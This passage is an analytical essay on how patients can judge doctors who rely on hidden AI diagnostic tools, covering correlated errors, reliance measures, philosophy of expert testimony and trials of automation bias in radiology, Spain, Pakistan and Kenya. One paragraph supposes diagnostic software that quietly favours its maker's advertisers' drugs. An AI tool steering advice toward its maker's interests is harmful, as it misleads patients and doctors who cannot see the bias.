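A patient's experience barely supports even a reasonable hunch about which kind of doctor he has. If he starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, ten right diagnoses in a row on routine cases raise the chance that his is the discriminating one from 50% to only 58%, while ten in a row on unusual cases would raise it to 96%. Someone with a rare chronic illness who has seen the same specialist for years might therefore learn something useful about her, if he finds out each time whether she was right. Most people have no such run of cases. If one consultation in 20 is unusual,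 56 unusual cases take 1,120 consultations, and the patient would also have to know which ones were unusual.

Clients therefore cannot calibrate their trust from personal experience of routine cases. A patient who expects about 90% from either doctor is nearly right on those cases. In an unusual case, the same expectation is only a little too high for the discriminating doctor but 30 percentage points too high for the doctor who always defers, and nothing in the patient's experience of routine cases would have warned him.

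A clinic can judge much better than a single patient how good a doctor and an AI tool are together, because it can pool outcomes across patients and knows which cases were unusual. If it keeps the doctor's first opinion, the tool's answer and the final advice, it can also compare them.

### When the expert and the tool make the same mistakes

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in the arithmetic, because a clot that looks like a strain may fool both doctor and software. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the share of cases that both get wrong when their errors have a correlation of ρ. In the notation used here it is:

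both wrong = (1 − h)(1 − a) + ρ√[h(1 − h)a(1 − a)]

With *h* = 0.80 and *a* = 0.90, a correlation of 0.3 between the doctor's errors and the tool's raises the number of patients both misdiagnose from 20 in 1,000 to 56. This leaves fewer cases in which one can correct the other, and the discriminating doctor's joint accuracy falls from 0.928 to 0.906. The doctor who always defers stays at 0.90, and telling the two doctors apart would now take over 33,000 outcomes from each. Once the correlation passes about 0.39, the discriminating doctor does worse than the tool alone, and her patients would be better off if she always deferred to it. Correlation matters less to a doctor whose *p* and *q* are close together, because she gained little from the disagreements anyway.

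Overlapping errors also make agreement between doctor and tool weaker evidence that they are right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating agreement between two sources as independent confirmation when their errors overlap. When doctor and tool agree, they are both wrong about 3% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 7% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. A doctor can neglect this correlation, and a patient who hears that "the computer thinks so too" can easily do the same.

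The correlation between people's errors and an AI tool's seems to vary a great deal with the task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of the language model GPT-5. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events, but only 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian cut the first correlation to 0.50 and made the second negative, though most of the other prompts they tried made little difference. These were numerical forecasts, so the figures do not apply directly to a diagnosis.

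In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study of 30 mammograms, the AI did badly on seven cases and most radiologists erred on six, with one case in common. If the errors were independent, about 1.4 cases would be expected to overlap, so the result shows no sign of correlation, but 30 cases are too few to rule it out. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that masses made up about 41% of the cancers that AI missed and about 41% of those that human readers missed. A shared difficulty with masses makes overlapping errors more likely, but AI and human readers may still miss cancers in different patients.

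An expert and a tool that each have a good record can still do worse together than either would alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for two perfectly calibrated forecasters, meaning that whatever either one calls 70% likely happens 70% of the time. A fixed rule, such as averaging their two probabilities or going with the more confident one, turns those probabilities into a yes or no. Every such rule does worse than the *less* accurate forecaster in some situations, unless it in effect always defers to the same forecaster.

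An expert's or a tool's confidence can be reliable overall but unreliable in the cases where the other disagrees. A doctor who is 95% sure may be right 95% of the time across all her patients, but much less often when a good tool contradicts her. According to Peng and colleagues, either party can safely overrule the other when it is certain. Otherwise, guaranteeing how well the two perform together requires independent errors or data on how they behave together.

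### How researchers measure the match

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores changed when researchers changed how trustworthy a system was. The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But ratings can miss changes that show up in people's behavior. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an automated aid became more reliable for one group of participants and less reliable for another. Neither group's trust ratings changed, yet people depended on the aid more as it improved and less as it got worse.

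The alternative to ratings is to watch what people do. Two common measures of reliance are the *agreement fraction*, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Ratings predict this behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings accounted for 18% of the variation in how often they followed AI advice. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI.

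How often people follow a tool is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time, with users who follow it two thirds of the time. The users are always right if they override it only when it is wrong, but right just a third of the time if they override it only when it is right. The discriminating doctor in the table takes the tool's answer in 160 of 260 disagreements. A doctor who took it in 160 of them at random would rely on the tool just as often but score 0.862 instead of 0.928.

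Measures of *appropriate reliance* assess whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. One of them, *relative AI reliance*, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it, equals *p* in the formula, and another, *relative self-reliance*, equals 1 − *q*. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took this approach. Another ten used an older one, which considers only whether the final decision follows right advice and departs from wrong advice. When the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, only the older approach counts this as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing.

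Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not reveal appropriate reliance, because people may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Küper and colleagues' findings on dermatologists support this, and they are a useful check because 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its right advice (higher *p*) and also more of its wrong advice (higher *q*), which is a step towards deferring to the AI rather than telling good advice from bad.

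In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) had 293 people guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI. Some versions of the task took into account the participant's chance of being right about each case as well as the AI's. People in those versions relied on the AI more appropriately than people who saw only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong, but most of their ratings of the experience were no different.

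Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that appropriate reliance counts accepting wrong advice as a fault even when accepting it was the sensible choice. A doctor who can't tell which of the tool's answers are wrong does best to accept them all, since 0.90 is higher than 0.80. Her *q* is then 1, which looks like the worst possible over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead divide the loss into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from following it in the wrong cases. A doctor who always defers can have only the first kind of loss, and she has none if nothing in the cases could have shown her where the tool was wrong.

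A single score can also hide what changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that they helped people spot wrong advice. Participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Studies should therefore report *p* and *q* separately.

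### Measures for a client who never sees the advice

These measures suit the doctor. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines each outcome by a person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. The patient doesn't see the advice, so he has no *p* or *q* with respect to the tool. He can still rate the doctor. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants rated the human expert on pairs of adjectives such as "competent" and "incompetent". But nobody can say whether six out of seven for competence is too high for a doctor whose joint accuracy is 0.928.

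Researchers could test whether patients' trust follows joint competence by asking them how many of 100 people with the same complaint this doctor would diagnose correctly. They could compare the answer with her joint accuracy with the tool, which an experimenter can set and a hospital can audit. They could then change how she handles disagreements with the tool, keeping her own skill and the tool the same, so that joint accuracy falls from 0.928 to 0.772. If patients who see only her advice and its results give the same number as before, their trust is not following joint competence.

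Here too, researchers can measure behaviour instead of using a questionnaire. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) compares people's trust in an investment adviser with their investment behaviour, and measures their trust again after they learn how the investment did over five imaginary years. In medicine, researchers could record whether patients take their tablets, ask for a second opinion or return to the same doctor. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also describes studies that measure whether people decide better with the AI than without it, instead of measuring reliance. A similar study of patients would test whether those who follow the doctor's advice do better than they would have done by going elsewhere.

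We can also define *p* and *q* for a patient and his doctor, where *p* is how often he follows her final advice when it is right and *q* is how often he follows it when it is wrong. He can seldom tell right advice from wrong in a single consultation, so *p* and *q* will usually be close for any one doctor. He can do better at choosing which doctor to follow. To detect this, a study needs several experts whose accuracy with their tools is known and differs from one expert to another. Comparing one expert who uses AI with one who does not isn't enough.

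## How a layperson judges an expert, and what hidden AI does to each cue

A patient has to judge which doctor to follow without knowing medicine. Hardwig's defence of relying on experts requires only that the patient have good reasons to think that the doctor has good reasons for what she says. If she tells him that he has a clot in his leg, the patient's reasons for believing her concern the doctor and not his leg, and knowing that she has evidence for a clot does not strengthen the case for one. Hardwig still counts the patient's belief as rational. Otherwise, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since nobody can check more than a little of what it knows.

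All this depends on the patient having good reasons to rely on the doctor. Hardwig later called such trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that it need not be, because a layperson can have evidence about the expert. He imagines someone in a parked car with his eyes shut while a man describes the make and colour of passing cars. Believing the man seems reasonable until the listener opens his eyes and sees that the man is blindfolded.

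Suppose the blindfolded man has an earpiece, and someone who can see the road clearly is telling him what to say. His descriptions may be accurate, but they no longer depend on his eyesight, so the listener would need to know about the person instructing him. A patient whose doctor uses a hidden tool is in a similar position to the listener, except that the patient has no visible sign, like the blindfold, that the doctor's answers may come from another source.

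Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and track record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticizes this approach but concedes that it has a good rationale, because experts' training gives them too great an advantage for a novice to settle the question himself. A patient with only one doctor can use the same evidence to decide how far to trust her.

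### Arguments that cost little to write

A novice can rarely check an expert's premises, but he can notice how she argues. If she answers every objection and her rival answers none, she probably knows more. Goldman calls this *indirect* justification, because the novice first infers that she is an expert from how she argues, and then accepts her conclusion. The inference works as long as people who know the subject find it easier to argue well than people who don't.

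Suppose that 70% of the experts in a field are competent. Before AI, 80% of the competent ones wrote well-argued reports, and so did 30% of the incompetent ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the author of a well-argued report was competent was:

(0.70 × 0.80) ÷ (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.56 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.86

With AI, 95% of competent experts and 85% of incompetent ones write such reports, and the chance becomes:

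(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 0.665 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.72

A well-argued report should now barely change the client's mind. If he doesn't know about the AI and uses the old rule, he overtrusts the expert by 14 percentage points. A badly argued report still lowers the chance that the expert is competent to 0.44, nearly as low as the 0.40 before. But only 8% of experts now write one, down from 35%, so the report no longer exposes most incompetent experts.

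The example assumes that AI improves the reports without changing the advice. If the tool also raised the share of competent experts from 70% to 85%, a well-argued report would again justify a confidence of 0.86, and the client who had never heard about the AI would be right by luck.

The clearest evidence that AI has weakened written signals comes from freelance work. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a bid. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Afterward, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer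 predicted successful completion. When the researchers simulated a market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Employers could not see who used it. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and it fell even for letters that workers had written without the tool. Employers evidently came to rely less on tailoring, and the experienced ones changed the most. But the average job drew about 51 bids, so they had plenty of letters to compare. A patient who reads only a handful of specialists' reports might never notice a similar change in them.

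AI can make experts either harder or easier to tell from everyone else. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, treat the quality of a pitch as the sum of effort, expertise, the boost from AI and random noise. In their model, the effect of AI depends on how the boost varies with expertise. If it goes somewhat more to non-experts, pitches become more alike and evaluators make more mistakes. If it goes overwhelmingly to experts, a good pitch becomes a better sign of expertise.

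The researchers tested this by having job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. The experiments involved over 1,100 people, according to Columbia Business School. Access to AI increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%, a much smaller effect than in the invented example. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, AI helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged those writers more accurately. Similarly, a good doctor who struggles to write in her patients' language might seem as competent as she is only when AI helps her.

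Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. The exact size of this reversal is uncertain because the detection method works from abstracts and misses authors who edit heavily. A reader can hold complex prose against an AI-assisted paper only if he knows that AI assisted it.

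### Confidence as a cue

Goldman thinks quick, smooth answers may show that an expert has already considered the objections, but he calls this evidence tenuous because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer this way. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in court. Clients still give manner a good deal of weight. In a 2008 survey cited in ABMS's *Board Certification Remains Important to Consumers*, communication skills and bedside manner were among the most important factors in choosing a doctor.

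Hidden AI could make a doctor's confidence a better cue or a worse one. When the discriminating doctor from the earlier table initially agrees with the tool, her advice is right about 97% of the time, and when they initially disagree, it is right 80% of the time. If she sounds sure when they agree and hesitant when they don't, her patient can use her confidence to judge her advice, even if he knows nothing about the tool. The doctor who always defers is right only 69% of the time when she and the tool disagree. If she delivers its answer in her usual assured tone, her patient has no warning that they disagreed.

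### Second opinions from the same tool

Agreement among experts can also mislead. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, his followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word, no matter how many of them there are.

He shows why with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the hypothesis that there is a clot, X the event that one doctor believes it, and Y the event that another doctor believes it too. The strength of the evidence from both is:

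[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The part before the multiplication sign is the strength of the first doctor's opinion, and the second bracket is what the second doctor adds. If she is equally likely to agree with him whether or not there is a clot, the second bracket equals 1 and she adds nothing, even if she agrees only 80% of the time. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

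Two doctors who have never met can both repeat the same software's answers without evaluating them. This is a realistic possibility because so many American clinicians use OpenEvidence. If the tool is right 90% of the time and both doctors always defer to it, they will always agree, and they will be right 90% of the time, as often as one of them alone.

The loss is much smaller if the doctors judge the tool's advice for themselves. One discriminating doctor gives wrong advice 7.2% of the time. If two of them share a tool and their own errors are independent, they are wrong in 1.6% of the cases where they agree. If they used different tools whose errors were also independent, the figure would be 0.6%. A second opinion from a doctor who uses the same software is therefore still well worth having, provided she is willing to contradict the software.

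Doctors who use different tools may not be fully independent either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula converts *n* sources whose errors have a correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

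n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

By this formula, the three companies' models were together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives about 1.4 for ten agents running on the same model.

Better tools may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had a larger share of their errors in common.

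Some of this overlap may arise only because certain questions are hard. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models which succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither depends on the other. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) adjusts for difficulty in an analysis of human forecasters. Those on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Those who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. This suggests that a common source of information reduces independence more than a common education does, although a forecasting course involves far less training than a medical degree.

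It is less clear whether experts absorb their tools' errors. Spiro looked for this among forecasters on the website Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared and detected no influence. But he compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after the start of February 2023, when few people could have relied on ChatGPT for long. The study also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

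*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) sensibly proposes counting a later opinion in a team of AI agents as real support only if the agent has re-examined the source material and contributed something new. A patient could apply the same rule to doctors by asking a second one to examine him before she reads the first doctor's notes or opens any software.

### Credentials earned without the tool

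Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts certify newcomers who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. According to ABMS, the American body that oversees the certification of medical specialists, 91% of people in the 2008 survey called certification an important factor in choosing a doctor. ABMS has an interest in that finding, but independent evidence suggests that the exams reflect how well doctors care for patients. Medical Economics' *Better scores equate to better patient care from new physicians* describes a study of nearly 70,000 hospital patients, in which those treated by doctors with high exam scores were more likely to survive and less likely to return to hospital.

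An exam taken without AI measures how accurate a doctor is on her own. Suppose one doctor is right 85% of the time without help and another 75%, and both use the tool that is right 90% of the time. If the weaker doctor handles disagreements with the tool like the discriminating doctor, she is right 91.5% of the time when using it. If the stronger doctor accepts mostly wrong advice, like the last doctor in the earlier table, she is right 80.9% of the time. A patient who chose by exam results would then pick the doctor who is less accurate with the tool.

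If an AI tool makes doctors more alike in accuracy, exam scores no longer help a patient predict who will give the best advice. The patient may lose little by this, because he also has less reason to care which doctor he sees. In one part of the comparison reported in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists' accuracy varied widely without AI but lay between 46.67% and 50% with it.

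### The interests of the tool's maker

A novice can sometimes find out who pays an expert, and this can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

A doctor may have no stake in her advice while the maker of her hidden software does. Suppose the maker sells advertising to drug companies, and the software recommends their products a little too readily. The doctor could truthfully say that she takes no money from the industry, and her patient would be wrongly reassured. Another doctor using the same software would tend to favor the same products. Goldman regards bias across a whole field as harder to detect than one person's financial interest, since others in the field who corroborate a claim may share the bias.

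A tool can also counteract bias from an expert's own interests. A surgeon who earns more by operating might reconsider if software with no stake in the choice recommends physiotherapy. The cancer drug figures don't show how much AI makers' interests affect advice, and a patient who doesn't know which tool his doctor uses can't investigate that influence.

### Records from before and after the tool

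Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a layperson who can't judge an expert's answer when she gives it may find it easy to judge later. Ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a patient who could not have chosen his own treatment can see that it worked. A doctor who repeatedly picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to be guessing.

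A novice infers from such successes that the expert has special knowledge and a method for applying it. This inference can still be right when the expert uses a hidden tool. Goldman's definition of expertise includes knowing how to use "some external apparatus or data-banks", so a doctor who gets good answers because she uses software well is an expert by his standard.

An expert's track record can mislead when she earned it under different conditions. A doctor's results from before she had the tool may be better or worse than her results with it, as the earlier table showed. Goldman also allows laypeople to trust those whom proven experts have trained. That is riskier if the teacher's record depended on software, because her students may have learned less from her than her results suggest.

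### How well clients judged experts before AI

Evidence from medicine suggests that patients were not good judges of their doctors even before hidden AI. RAND's *Patients' Ratings of Their Medical Care Do Not Reflect the Technical Quality* (2006) describes a study of vulnerable older people who rated their care 9 out of 10 on average. Their medical records showed that they had received the recommended care only 55% of the time.

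*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) compared the online ratings of 614 American heart surgeons with the death rates of their bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The correlation was −0.06, which chance could easily explain. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5 both for the quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates and for the quarter with the highest. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, because the median surgeon had four reviews and, with an average death rate of 1.68%, one or two deaths more or fewer can make a surgeon look very bad or very good.

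Other doctors' opinions do not match patients' ratings much better. McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018), in *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*, found no overall difference in ratings between doctors whom their peers had named among the country's best and other doctors, although ratings did differ in four specialties, including family medicine and paediatrics.

Some studies have found a closer link between ratings and quality. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that doctors with higher Yelp ratings had better credentials and followed clinical guidelines more closely. *The relationship between patients' perception of care* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010) compared the technical performance of 927 hospitals with patients' overall ratings and their willingness to recommend the hospitals, and found correlations from 0.15 to 0.63. A hospital's rating combines the experiences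 of many patients, which may be why it tracks quality better than a surgeon's four reviews do.

The gap between trust and competence in medicine therefore predates hidden AI, and where ratings never followed a doctor's skill, AI could do little to make them less informative. In freelance work, however, AI damaged a cue that had worked. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the correlation between the quality of a worker's proposal and the worker's ability was 0.55 before language models.

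Clients who stop trusting a damaged cue may switch to one that is no better. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22% after the platform introduced its writing tool. Yet Galdin and Silbert found that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal and the bid, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Kusumegi and colleagues expect a similar shift in science, where editors who can no longer go by the writing may rely on an author's pedigree and institution. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs workers completed, so the switch to reputation did no visible harm in the five months they observed. Newcomers have the most to lose from the switch, since they have no reputation and can no longer make up for that by writing a good letter.

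## Trials of experts who receive AI advice

Researchers have tried to measure how often experts who use AI tools are right through two kinds of trial. In laboratory trials, they give experts invented cases and advice whose quality they control. In field trials, they compare results with and without a tool in working clinics. In most of the laboratory trials, experts followed bad advice too readily. Results from the clinics were more mixed, and in Kenya the more common mistake was ignoring good advice.

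### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

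These alarming figures come from an artificial situation. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI and made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists would get 62% of images right. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists deferred to them just as much, they would get 77% right. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how many images the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion.

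Experience seems to give some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which residents at two levels of radiology training judged written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among the more advanced residents, though with only 20 residents, the true difference could be much smaller. Still, seniority is one of the few signs of good tool use that a patient can often see. It is not very reassuring, since even the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

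Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion deferred to it more. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but had not expected to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians. Patients can't see whether their clinician formed an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion.

Doctors trained in the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of automation bias with ChatGPT-4o. The results first appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and have since been published in a journal. The trial gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output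 critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

The physicians could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and they could also use conventional resources. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

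Those averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the group did as well as the other physicians on those cases, its first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That is a large drop, but the physicians would still usually have reached the right diagnosis, despite the flawed advice or without reading it.

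Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result reflects the effect of misleading information in general rather than automation bias. The objection seems fair, because a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter can also mislead a doctor, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague. The distinction hardly matters to the patient, because the formula for joint accuracy depends on how often his doctor follows wrong advice, not on why. It matters more to anyone designing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, they need to learn to doubt them, but if any plausible wrong suggestion misleads them, they may do better to write down their own diagnosis before they see anyone else's.

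### How many of the mistakes doctors would have made anyway

The trial in Pakistan also had no group that worked without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Spanish simulation that compared consultations with and without AI advice. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately difficult. In 140 of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant still generated suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

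The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the right one was among them 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first-named diagnosis was right 57% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a smaller gain that chance could explain. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is one of the institutions behind the study.

The assistant also ran with its output hidden from doctors, so the study shows how often they made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. The table gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched one the assistant rated as likely.

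| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor could not see it | Doctor could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestions matched them 57% of the time, as the last column shows, but doctors who had not seen them still matched them 40% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctors and the assistant. The 57% therefore overstates how often doctors copied the assistant's mistakes. Seeing a suggestion raised the match rate by about 17 percentage points when it was wrong and about 18 when it was right. The doctors seem to have moved towards the assistant's suggestions without much regard for whether they were right, and their overall accuracy improved because the suggestions were right more often than not. The samples are small, however, and chance could explain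 the increase for wrong suggestions.

The assistant appeared to help most on hard cases. Accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest quarter. If the pattern is real, a patient with a simple complaint would be slightly better off with a doctor who didn't use the assistant. But Cusacovich and colleagues rated a case as hard if the unassisted doctors in the same experiment had done badly on it, and there were only about three unassisted consultations per case. Some cases will have looked hard because two or three doctors happened to slip up, and other doctors would have done better on them with or without AI. Similarly, some cases will have looked easy because the few unassisted doctors happened to do well. The researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

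### Warning the doctor about doubtful advice

A tool could help a doctor tell good advice from bad by signalling when its own answer is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who had these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

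The result is encouraging, but the test was probably easier than real life. The researchers planted the errors, and another model has a good chance of noticing a planted error because it would not have made that error itself. If models from different companies share diagnostic mistakes in real cases, as they shared forecasting errors in Spiro's comparison, the light will sometimes be green for the answers the doctor most needs to question.

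### Ignoring good advice

Doctors can also go wrong by sticking to their own opinion. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access gained almost nothing from a tool that was much better than they were, like the doctor in the earlier table who ignores her tool. Medical Economics attributes part of this kind of loss to *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

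The best evidence from practice comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 clinical officers had the help of a tool called AI Consult and 51 did not. AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the notes as the officer typed them, and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful.

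An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in 28.4%.

Automation bias can hardly explain these results. They may differ from the laboratory findings partly because a red alert appears only after the officer has written something that the tool classifies as wrong, when she has already committed herself. That order guards against deference, but it also seems to make good advice easier to dismiss. The Kenyan officers also had real patients in front of them, and may have known things about them that were not in the notes available to the tool and the panel.

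### Whether patients did better, and whether they could tell

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, reported that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The 2026 trial measured whether patients recovered. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but that could also be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

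The officers' work did improve. In 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Better plans may have made little difference to the outcome because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, and two weeks is a short time to see an effect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She says she would have missed it without AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A handful of such cases could justify a tool that costs four cents per patient, but they would barely affect the results of a trial this size.

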